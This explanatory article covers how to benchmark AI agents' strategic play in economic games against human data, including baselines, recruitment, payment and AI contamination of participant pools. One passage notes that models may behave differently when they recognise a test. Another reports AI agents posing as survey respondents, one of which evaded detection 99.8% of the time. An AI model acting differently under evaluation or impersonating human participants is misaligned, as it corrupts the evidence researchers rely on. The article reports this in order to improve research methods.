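# Benchmarking the strategic behaviour of AI agents against human data

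## What it means to compare an AI agent's strategic behaviour with people's

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions or sends messages to carry out a task. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some agents already buy goods for their users, and marketplaces where agents bargain on both sides are beginning to appear. In these dealings, what one party gets also depends on what the other does. Game theorists call any such situation a game, and they call behaviour strategic when a player takes the others' likely choices into account.

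Benchmarking an agent's strategic behaviour against human data means giving the agent a game that people have also played and comparing its choices with theirs. Economists and psychologists have run such games with human participants for decades, often for real money, and the human baseline is the measured behaviour of a stated group of people. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) says the comparison matters when agents deal directly with people and when researchers use agents as stand-ins for people in studies of human behaviour. A firm that sends an agent into a negotiation needs evidence of how well it bargains, while a psychologist who puts an agent in a participant's place needs evidence that it bargains as the participant would, including any mistakes.

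### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to cooperate or to defect. Each then receives a payoff, in points or money, that depends on both decisions:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 10 each | 0 for you, 15 for your partner |
| **You defect** | 15 for you, 0 for your partner | 5 each |

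These payoffs belong to a grid of 121 games that Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues tested on more than five hundred visitors at a games festival in Barcelona in 2014. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues later ran the same grid with three LLMs in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation* (2025).

A player's best response is the action that earns the most given how the others actually play. In the prisoner's dilemma it never changes: defection earns 15 instead of 10 against a cooperator, and 5 instead of 0 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, give the formal condition, which in standard notation reads, for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $\sigma_i$,

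$$U_i(\sigma_i^*, \sigma_{-i}^*) \geq U_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}^*).$$

Here $U_i$ is the player's expected payoff, $\sigma_{-i}$ is everyone else's strategies, and the star marks the equilibrium. A strategy may be mixed, meaning that the player chooses among actions with set probabilities. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, and it gives each player 5, when each would get 10 if both cooperated.

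Many people cooperate anyway. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, cites meta-analyses that put human cooperation at about 37% in one-shot games, which are played only once with a given partner. Players have more reason to cooperate when they play repeatedly with the same partner, because they can reward or punish earlier moves. But if everyone knows which round is the last, theory still predicts defection in every round. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect then. Since cooperating in the round before can't change that, they defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

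Researchers also use several other games. In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each member gains by holding back. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation pays best but cooperating alone pays worst, so each player has to decide whether to trust the other. In the guessing game, also known as the beauty contest, players pick a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to a fixed fraction of the average, commonly two-thirds, wins.

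### Three yardsticks

Equilibrium is the easiest standard to apply when judging an agent's play, because it can be calculated without recruiting participants. But it assumes that every player reasons perfectly and expects the others to do the same. Jia and colleagues argue that this assumption makes equilibrium an incomplete measure for LLMs, and a circular one for testing how rational an LLM is.

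The assumption is also a practical problem, because an agent that plays the equilibrium against people does badly in both the guessing game and the ultimatum game. In the guessing game, the equilibrium guess is 0, but people's first guesses average around 37, so when the target is two-thirds of the average, a guess near 25 beats a guess of 0. In the ultimatum game, a proposer who expects the other player to be purely self-interested offers next to nothing, but people almost never accept offers below a tenth of the sum, according to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a review. The stag hunt has two equilibria, one in which both players cooperate and one in which both defect, and the definition of equilibrium gives no reason to prefer either.

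Whether an AI agent's behaviour seems surprising can depend on what it is compared with. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that LLMs are surprisingly cooperative in games that reward self-interest and surprisingly poor at games that require coordination. Any cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is surprising relative to the equilibrium, but an LLM would have to cooperate much more often than people do for its cooperation to be surprising by human standards.

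Comparing AI agents with one another avoids the assumption of perfect reasoning, but it produces only a ranking. Jia and colleagues estimated the reasoning depth of 22 models and found o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 ahead in most games. Those models have since been superseded, and the ranking alone doesn't show whether any of the 22 played better or worse than people.

Affonso had 25 newer models, up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, play 38 games. Their coordination rates fell between 0.62 and 0.85, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of only 0.06. The models therefore coordinate at similar rates, but only human data can show whether people coordinate more or less often. The same models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The human rate of 37% shows that some models cooperate less than people and others more.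 This comparison is loose, however, because the people played once, while the models played ten rounds with the full history in view.

People have no single rate of cooperation, so a human baseline means little unless it specifies the game and the group of people who played it. In one of the two set-ups in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 28.5% of the time on average, while several open-source models cooperated more than 80% of the time. Across the whole Barcelona grid, which mixes easy and hard games, people cooperated 48% of the time.

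The human rate is a level that real players reach with limited attention and reasoning, but it is not a target. If two sellers cooperate by keeping prices high, their customers pay more, so matching people's willingness to do this would not be a merit in an agent.

### Four claims and their measures

Reports that an agent is "human-like" or "better than humans" at a game can mean at least four things.

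| Claim | What it asserts | Measure that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The agent reaches its stated goal as well as people do | Payoff or win rate against the same opponents |
| Propensity | The agent tends to cooperate, lie or punish more or less often than people | Frequency of the choice in each condition |
| Resemblance | The agent's choices show the same spread and pattern as people's | Distance between the two distributions of choices, over many games |
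| Prediction | The agent's output forecasts what people will do | Probability it gave to people's actual choices, in new games |

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides a clean test of competence. In its inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Sixty-seven people and about fifty runs of each model set-up played the employee for 150 rounds. All faced the same adaptive algorithm, so differences in payoff could not come from differences in opponents. GPT-5 earned 26.6 on average, which did not differ significantly from the human result, though the confidence interval does not rule out a moderate human lead. Under the ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek earned far less than people. In a second game, a version of rock-paper-scissors against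 opponents of three levels of sophistication, GPT-5 outperformed the human participants.

Propensity has a different logic. More competence is always at least as good for the player, but one can have too much or too little of a tendency. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put this into a formula. The standard model from educational testing makes the chance of success rise steadily with ability $\theta$:

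$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)),$$

where $b$ is the difficulty of the task, $a$ sets how steep the rise is, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. For a propensity they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)).$$

Success is now likely only when $\theta$ lies between $b_l$ and $b_u$, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15, but a reckless chooser takes the 1% chance of $500 and a timid one takes the certain $10. Cooperation is similar, since an agent that cooperates too much invites exploitation and one that cooperates too little misses gains with a willing partner.

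Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the method on traits such as risk aversion and introversion, using multiple-choice questions and no second player. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends it to further traits, again with synthetic test items. For games, the usual measure is still how often a player makes a given choice, preferably broken down by condition. Affonso's results show why the breakdown matters. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in about 56% of its decisions overall but in none of its last rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of last rounds, compared with 10 to 20% for people in comparable games.

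*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes human-level systems, which score as well as people, from human-like systems, which give the same spread of answers and make the same kinds of error as people, and so may well score lower. To measure resemblance, the paper recommends comparing whole distributions, using measures such as the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how much probability one has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. In a single game with two choices, this is just the difference between two cooperation rates, so a small difference is weak evidence of resemblance. A claim of resemblance should be taken seriously only if it holds across many games or conditions.

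The prediction claim is about people's choices, and the agent's own play matters only as a means of forecasting them. *General Social Agents* (2025) prompted LLM agents with ideas from the theory of strategic reasoning and scored them by the probability they gave to people's actual choices. Those agents predicted the human responses better in more games than any rival model did, including the cognitive hierarchy model, which describes players by how many steps they reason about others. About 53% of the people chose one of the three options the agents had rated most probable.

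### A worked example

A small calculation shows how far two of these claims can come apart. Take the payoffs in the table above and suppose, with invented rates, that people cooperate 40% of the time and an agent 70%. Each player decides independently and the game is one-shot. For a player who cooperates with probability $p$ and meets a partner who cooperates with probability $q$, the expected payoff simplifies to

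$$5 + 10q - 5p.$$

In words, a player's own cooperation costs that player 5 points and hands the partner 10.

| Pairing | First player's average | Second player's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with person | 7.0 | 7.0 | 14.0 |
| Agent with person | 5.5 | 10.0 | 15.5 |
| Agent with agent | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.0 |

The agent's propensity to cooperate is higher than people's in every row where it appears, regardless of its partner, but its earnings depend on who the partner is. Against people it averages 5.5, which is 1.5 less than people earn from each other. Two copies of it average 8.5 each, 1.5 more than two people. The agent would therefore appear to beat the human baseline in a study that paired it only with copies of itself, and to fall short of that baseline in a study that paired it with people.

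The formula also shows that the agent's advantage comes from its partner. The agent earns 8.5 because it is playing a copy of itself, which cooperates often. With any given partner, it earns 1.5 points less than a person would, because it cooperates 30 percentage points more often and each percentage point lowers its earnings by 0.05. So on the stated goal of earning points for itself, the agent is the weaker player when the opponents are equal. If the goal is instead to raise the total for both sides, the agent is the stronger player again, because the total rises with each agent that replaces a person. A claim of competence therefore needs to specify both the goal and the opponents.

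All of this changes in a repeated game, where people might respond to the agent's generosity by cooperating more, or learn that they can exploit it.

### Why evidence for one claim does not carry over to another

Published results show the same kind of gap between competence and propensity. Affonso found that the 25 models were fairly similar in strategic depth and competitive play but that their cooperation rates differed 48-fold, and concluded that capability tests cannot reveal how cooperative a model is. Cooperation rates cannot reveal capability either, because a high rate may come from an agent that understands the game and prefers to share, or from one that has not worked out that defecting has a higher payoff.

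Becoming more competent can even make a model less like people. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, asked more than 450 people and a range of models to estimate the expected outcome of 121 board games, most of them new. Up to a point, better models came closer both to people and to the optimal answers. But between OpenAI's o3 and its successor GPT-5, the fit to the optimal answers rose from an R² of 0.71 to 0.82 (1 would be a perfect fit), while the fit to people's judgements fell. People's judgements scored 0.62 against the optimal answers, so a model that surpasses people must eventually move away from their judgements. The participants and models judged the games without playing them, so it is unclear how strongly the effect carries over to play.

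A model's average cooperation rate is weak evidence that it behaves like people, as the Barcelona grid shows. People cooperated in 48.0% of cases, Llama in 40.2% and Qwen in 56.8%, so the two models were about equally far from the human average. But when Cera Palatsi and colleagues compared individual games, they found that Llama followed the human pattern while Qwen kept close to the Nash equilibrium. Both were small models from 2024, and Llama matched the human pattern only after the researchers guided its reasoning and filtered out illogical answers. When asked directly, it chose almost at random.

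An agent can do well on some apparent measures of resemblance without reproducing the variety in human behaviour. The 2025 review, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes work by Mei and colleagues in which an LLM's answers were, on average, more probable under the human distribution than a randomly chosen person's answers. The review points out that an agent can maximise such a score by always giving the most common human answer. With the invented figures above, an agent that always defects scores 0.60, because 60% of people defect, while a randomly chosen person scores 0.52 on average ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$).

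The review also questions whether an LLM that resembles people can be used to predict their behaviour. An economic theory has an internal logic that constrains what it predicts in a new situation, but an LLM that matches people in familiar games may not match them in new ones. The familiar games are also the ones likely to appear in its training data. This is why the table includes the requirement that predictions be tested on new games.

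Finally, an agent that predicts well does not necessarily play well. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple statistical probes on the internal activity of three open-weight models to recover what the models had inferred about hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy or cards. Acting optimally on that information would have raised the models' payoffs in about 95% of games. The opponents were programs or other LLMs, so the finding is about forecasting in general rather than about forecasting people, but nothing suggests that the models would use their inferences better against human opponents.

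*EnactToM* (2026) reports the same split in tasks that require agents to coordinate based on what others know. On its hard tasks, seven leading models averaged 45.0% on direct questions about beliefs, but none completed the tasks reliably. Reliable completion is a stricter measure than an average because it requires repeated success. Gemini-Pro still shows a large gap when both are scored as averages, with 63.3% on the questions and 6.7% on the tasks.

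An agent can also play well without predicting other players well. *Position* (2024), a critique of theory-of-mind benchmarks (tests of reasoning about other minds), describes a trained model that was better at adapting to its partner than at predicting what the partner would do. When Sohail and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict its opponent before each move, its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were worse than chance.

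### Measuring the parts or measuring the game

Because a cooperation rate can have so many causes, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues for measuring the causes directly. Her post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, advises against more prisoner's dilemma studies. She argues that toy games are too simple to show how agents will act in the world, while complex games make it hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. LLMs also react to a game's wording as well as its structure, and the classic games were probably in their training data. They may pursue goals so weakly that their "cooperation" reflects no intention, which would give false reassurance. They may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

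Her alternative is to study properties of agents one at a time. Researchers can study how a property affects outcomes between agents, or measure how much of it a given agent has. The post lists about thirty properties, among them altruism, spite, the ability to model others, trustworthiness, compliance with norms and resistance to exploitation. Many divide into a capability and a propensity, such as the ability to deceive and the tendency to do so. Researchers can test a single property with many tasks and wordings, and can more easily disguise the test.

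There is evidence that this can work. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that a propensity estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and that capabilities and propensities together predicted better than either alone. Tilli's point about weak goal pursuit is less convincing now than when she wrote. GPT-5 adjusts its depth of reasoning to its opponent, and a model that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth is taking into account that no rounds follow.

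The failures of transfer described above are the main reason to test agents in whole games. The models in *EnactToM* coordinated far less well than a test of their beliefs alone would have suggested. Cooperativeness may not carry over between games either, since Affonso found that models with high cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma demanded no less than others when bargaining. Earnings also depend on the partner, as the worked example shows, and a test of one agent in isolation cannot include the partner. Whole games are also a practical place to start a comparison with people, because the human data consist largely of choices in whole games.

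Tilli accepts that simulated scenarios are useful for checking predictions made from an agent's properties, and this seems the right use for them. Suppose an agent cooperates 70% of the time in a whole game where people cooperate 40% of the time. It may value its partner's payoff, expect its partner to cooperate, or have misread the payoffs. Tests of altruism, expectations and understanding can distinguish these explanations, and each implies a prediction that can be checked in another game. For instance, researchers could tell the agent that its partner has already defected. An agent that cooperated only because it expected cooperation in return should then stop, while an altruistic one may continue.

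## Finding or collecting the human data

A researcher who needs a human baseline can take it from a published experiment or recruit people and run the game again. Published data cost nothing and may cover tens of thousands of people, but the researcher has to give the agent the game exactly as the original participants saw it and cannot study conditions they never faced. Recruiting new participants removes these restrictions, but the cost usually keeps the sample to a few hundred people.

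The longer a result has been public, the more likely it is to have been in the model's training data, in addition to whatever the model has memorised about the game itself. New data avoid this problem but may include answers that participants got from ChatGPT, a risk that is absent from data collected before its release in November 2022. A researcher who can afford it should collect a small new sample for a published game. If the agent matches the old figures much better than the new ones, it may be reproducing published results.

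### Published collections

The largest collection in the table below comes from MobLab, an online platform on which instructors run economic games with their classes. Mei and colleagues used MobLab data in 2024 for a behavioural Turing test, to see whether a model's choices can pass for a person's. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) uses a newer extract of 119,147 choices by 78,657 people, mostly university students.

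Averages from a sample this large are very precise. In the dictator game, where one player divides a sum and the other has no say, 10,335 students gave away 25.7 out of 100 on average, with a standard error of about 0.2. But each student contributed at most one choice per game, so the data cannot show how people respond to a partner's earlier moves. Only 1,734 students played five or more of the games, so evidence on whether generous dictators also make generous ultimatum offers comes mainly from about 2% of the sample.

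Other collections cover more games with fewer people in each. For *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues generated 2,416 two-player games by computer, with two options per player. They recruited 4,900 people through Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants, and asked each to play twenty games. The players changed partners after every game and saw no results, so the data record first reactions. The Barcelona grid, which Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues published in *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games* (2016), contains 8,366 decisions across 121 games.

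The larger collection, from Zhu and colleagues, averages about 39 decisions per game, and the smaller Barcelona collection averages about 69. A cooperation rate near 50% in a single game therefore has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points in the larger collection and 12 in the smaller one. Both collections are better for testing whether an agent follows the human pattern across many games than for judging it on one.

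The results of Zhu and colleagues are also a reason not to borrow a human rate from a similar-looking game. A standard model of human play, with the same settings for every game, got 82% of the way from random guessing to the accuracy of a neural network trained on the data. Letting the settings vary from game to game raised this to 97%. People respond less consistently to payoffs in complex games, so a rate measured in a simple game is a poor baseline for a complex one.

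*Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) pools ten public datasets from older experiments. Some published datasets are tiny. For example, *Mining Determinism in Human Strategic Behavior* (2012) uses 600 rock-paper-scissors decisions by ten computer science students.

| Source | People | Games | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (MobLab) | 78,657, mostly university students | Ten roles in classic games, one choice per game | Class exercise |
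| Zhu and colleagues | 4,900 online workers | 2,416 two-player games, no feedback | Paid online work |
| Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues | 541 festival visitors | 121 two-player games, new partner each round | — |
| *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* | Participants in ten earlier studies | One-shot two-player games | Varies; in one study, 40 cents a point for one randomly chosen game |
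| *Mining Determinism in Human Strategic Behavior* | 10 students | Rock-paper-scissors, 30 rounds at a time | €0.02 a win, €0.01 a draw |

A dash means that anyone reusing the data has to take the payment rule from the original instructions.

None of these collections covers open negotiation or lying. MobLab has 5,291 proposers and as many responders in the ultimatum game, but each person only chose a number. Researchers studying these behaviours have to use other sources, such as a bargaining study with 216 people or transcripts of people playing Mafia.

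A published human baseline may also be less reliable than it appears. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) assessed 115 human baselines against a checklist they derived from research on measurement and AI evaluation. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably, even though developers often claim "super-human" performance. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) cite this work when noting that some reports claim a model scores above the human average without defining how expert those humans were.

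STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, but its questions about human baselines also apply to games. They cover who the participants were, how researchers recruited them and elicited their performance, what they scored, and how the human test differed from the AI test. Anyone reusing data from a game also needs to know who the opponents were and what participants believed about them, how points were converted into money, how many rounds participants expected, and what happened when someone left. For example, the Barcelona players did not know how many rounds they would play, so they could not plan to defect in the last one. An agent that knows the number of rounds can, so its behaviour is not directly comparable with theirs.

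### Which people to recruit

The right population depends on the claim the benchmark is meant to support. Students are a good baseline for claims about other students. They are cheap to recruit and have long taken part in economic experiments, but they are young and educated, and some have studied the games they are playing, so they are a doubtful baseline for claims about anyone else.

Online workers vary more in age and occupation, but an ordinary online sample still differs from the public. The Prolific respondents in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a study of legal interpretation, were more educated and more liberal than the population. Researchers can correct some of this with quotas. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,242 Americans on Prolific who roughly matched the country in gender, age and ethnicity,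 and paid them £9 an hour. Even with quotas, these people take part in studies for money and may have seen many similar games. Recruiting in public places avoids that problem but can bias the sample in other ways. At a games festival, for example, participants presumably like games more than most people do.

Experts are the right baseline when the agent will replace or face them, but they are hard to find. *Generative Gap Filling* had about 500 online respondents and only 48 lawyers and judges. For a game that takes time to learn, such as poker or Diplomacy, the baseline should be experienced players, because a beginner's losses may come from not knowing the rules well.

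In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a general standard. They recommend a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school degree. Participants would do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, response format and tools. Researchers would then report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each of ten abilities, including social cognition. Burnell and colleagues want a wide sample to cover the full range of human ability, and they add the education requirement because many real situations call for knowledge that people develop through schooling.

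This is a sensible default for the claim that an agent plays an unfamiliar game as well as most adults. It is the wrong standard for a propensity such as cooperation, because cooperating more than 90% of people do doesn't make an agent better than them. Burnell and colleagues leave a full account of propensities outside their proposal. The standard is also too low for an agent that will negotiate against professional buyers, and it doesn't suit an agent that stands in for a particular group in a study. If that group includes people who left school early, the education requirement excludes some of the people whose behaviour the agent should reproduce.

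### Payment, instructions and dropout

Participants in a game should get a base fee for their time and a bonus that depends on their points. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, defecting is tempting only if the points are worth something. When everyone gets the same flat fee, cooperating doesn't lower anyone's pay, so a high cooperation rate shows little about what people do when it would.

Researchers should explain how they set participants' pay more often than they do. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 online studies of people making decisions with AI. Of the 88 that described the parts of their pay scheme, 47 combined a base fee with a bonus, and researchers mostly gave no reason for the amounts they chose. A pilot can help researchers choose a scheme. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) ran one pilot with bonuses and one without before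 recruiting 650 Prolific workers for a question-answering study. The main study paid $5.00 plus ten cents for each correct answer.

When people play many games, experimenters can pay for one game drawn at random, as Costa-Gomes and colleagues did in 1998. Participants then have reason to take every game seriously, because any of them might count, and they cannot offset a risk in one game with caution in another. The stakes also have to be large enough for participants to notice. A student paid two cents a win would have earned only sixty cents for winning all thirty rounds of rock-paper-scissors.

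Before the first decision, participants should calculate the payoffs for a few example choices. Many will make a mistake. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports that about 9% of participants not suspected of using AI failed an ordinary reading check in a privacy survey. Prolific requires researchers to give participants a second attempt.

Whether to exclude participants who fail the comprehension check again depends on the claim being tested. A researcher who wants to know whether an agent plays as well as people who understand the game should exclude them and give the agent the same check. They should be kept if the aim is to find out whether the agent predicts what the public will do, because the public includes people who misread instructions.

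People learn the controls from a few practice rounds, but they also learn how others play, so a study of first reactions should use worked examples instead. A study of experienced play should give people and agents the same number of rounds to learn.

In a live group game, unlike a survey, one person who closes the browser can spoil the session for everyone else. If each member leaves with probability $d$, a group of $g$ people stays complete with probability $(1-d)^g$. With 5% dropout, 86% of three-person groups finish, and with 10% dropout only 73% do. Some experimenters replace missing players with software. In the Barcelona study, software filled in during the three sessions with an odd number of players, and random rematching kept anyone from facing it every time. This works when partners change each round, but in a long game with fixed partners, the remaining players respond to a program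 after the replacement, so their later choices no longer belong in a human-only baseline.

Exclusion rules can change the human baseline too. Brockbank and Vul recorded people playing rock-paper-scissors against simple programs, and *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* follows their rule of dropping games with fewer than 50 rounds. The rule removes people who barely tried, but it may also remove people who gave up because they were losing, which would inflate the human average. That paper also padded incomplete games to a fixed length, so researchers must exclude the padding when they compute win rates. Researchers should write down such rules before they see the results and report the human score with and without the excluded people.

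### Participants who use AI

Some participants ask a chatbot about single questions, and others have an agent complete the whole study. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) adds a third problem, especially relevant to games, which is that participants who suspect their partner is an LLM may cooperate, trust or disclose more or less than they would with a person, even if no LLM is involved.

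The most direct evidence on chatbot use by study participants comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their Prolific records, which covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT contributed to 1.00% of the submissions, and the rate did not rise over time. The rate for all AI services could be higher, because most of the people who donated their histories also used others.

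Higher estimates often measure something else. In the same sample, 68% of people had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, puts reported use at close to a third for text-heavy online work. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 73% of Prolific respondents reported no AI use when asked directly, and the rest reported only minor language revisions. Simple games should attract less AI use than essay questions, because picking one of two options is quicker than consulting a chatbot. But they are not immune, since about half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers.

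Suspected AI use among participants differs greatly between platforms. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same survey on Prolific and on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older marketplace for small online tasks. Based on copying, pasting and self-reports, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. Each group had only about fifty people, but the gap is too wide to be explained by sampling error. The flags do not prove that any participant used AI.

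Fully automated respondents seem rarer. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected agents in 11 to 16% of responses on MTurk and at most 1% elsewhere. The detected responses looked more like those of old-fashioned scripts than of LLMs. The quality of human responses varied far more. Platforms with their own participant pools gave the best data, at the lowest cost per usable response.

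Prolific funded that study, as Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports, and outside researchers cannot test the company's detection tool. Sean Westwood, who raised this criticism, had earlier built a survey agent that evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Chen, Urminsky and colleagues, 2026) found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform. Since 2.4% of people tested in person also failed, the platform with the lowest failure rate may have had about 4% agents, or fewer if online participants are less careful than those tested in person. This study and the Prolific-funded one both found large differences between platforms, but the rate on a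 typical platform remains uncertain.

Even low rates of AI use matter more in groups. If 1% of participants use AI, about 3% of three-person groups contain at least one of them, and at 8% the share rises to 22%. When a study compares people with AI, this contamination also tends to make agents look more human than they are. In the earlier invented example, people cooperate 40% of the time and the agent 70%. If 10% of the "human" answers come from a similar agent, the human baseline rises to 43% and the gap shrinks by a tenth. At 50% contamination, the baseline is 55% and the gap halves.

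Published data may already contain LLM-written answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers who collect written answers online. Of the 100 with experience of this, 44 had noticed LLM-written answers, and about one in seven of those 44 had kept them in the data without any special treatment.

Simple measures to stop participants using AI have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI, the number flagged for using it fell from four in fifty to none, which could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk lowered estimated AI use, but it was still at least 27.5%, and with pasting blocked, 29.4% of responses were useless, such as "yes" to open questions. Comprehension questions don't identify chatbots, because current models answer them easily.

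Tests of perception have worked better. *Generative Gap Filling* cites a study in which 98% of Prolific respondents but only 17% of AI agents passed a video check. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) hides a number in a moving pattern. Of 182 people, 99.5% read the number correctly, taking about eleven seconds on average, and none of the models tried could read it. Such gaps are likely to narrow as models improve.

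No single check is enough to detect AI agents among the participants. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues ran nine agents forty times each through a survey with many hidden checks. Every agent failed at least one, but different agents failed different ones. Written answers separated agents from people best, so a game experiment should include a short open question after the last decision, even if the researchers only want the choices. Cost no longer offers much protection, since several agents completed the survey for less than five cents, when people received £0.75. All of these agents ran on models that have since been superseded, so newer ones may be harder to catch.

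Screening workers may be more efficient than screening their answers. Sehgal and colleagues found that 5% of workers made 64% of the AI-assisted submissions, and that removing them would cut the rate of such submissions from 1.00% to 0.40%. Platforms have done little about these workers so far, and researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 decided cases in which the instructions clearly prohibited AI.

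### A worked recruitment plan

Suppose a researcher wants to compare people with an agent in a three-player public goods game. People play with people, and the agent plays with copies of itself. The researcher measures the average share of their money that each group's members contribute, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 15 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. The figures below are assumptions, and estimates from a pilot should replace them.

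The unit to count is the group, because members react to one another and their choices are not independent. If individual contributions have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 30 points and a correlation $\rho$ of 0.5 within groups, the variance of a group's average is

$$\sigma_g^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{3}(1 + 2\rho) = \frac{900}{3} \times 2 = 600.$$

The number of groups needed on each side is then approximately

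$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma_g^2}{\Delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 600}{15^2} \approx 41.8,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference to detect, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The researcher needs 42 complete human groups, or 126 people. Treating the members as independent would have given 21 groups, half the number actually needed.

More than 126 people have to start for 42 groups of three to finish. If each person has a 5% chance of dropping out, 49 groups, or 147 people, have to start. If 10% of participants also fail the comprehension check and 5% of the rest never find partners, the researcher has to recruit 172 people.

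A twenty-minute session at $12 an hour costs $4 per person, plus an average bonus of $2. Participants who fail the check get $1, and those left without partners get $2 for waiting. The total is $915 if everyone who enters a group receives full pay. A platform fee of one third, also an assumption, raises it to $1,220.

| Difference to detect | Complete human groups | People to recruit | Approximate cost |
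|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 24 | 99 | $700 |
| 15 points | 42 | 172 | $1,220 |
| 10 points | 95 | 390 | $2,760 |

The researcher can save money by running more agent groups and fewer human groups, since agent groups usually cost less. If the variance is the same on both sides, 27 human groups and 108 agent groups are enough to detect the 15-point difference. The human groups then cost about $800.

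Experts would cost far more. At $150 an hour, the 147 people who enter groups would cost $7,350 before bonuses and fees, and there may not be enough experts available at any price. The 48 lawyers and judges in *Generative Gap Filling* would make sixteen groups of three. Comparing them with sixteen agent groups would reliably detect only differences of about 24 points or more.

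## Giving people and AI agents the same task

A researcher comparing an agent with human data has to give the agent the same game that people played. If people had ten seconds for each move and the agent had no time limit, the agent may score higher only because of the extra time. In a matched protocol, people and agents get the same rules, information, payoffs and opponents, so none of these can explain a difference in their results.

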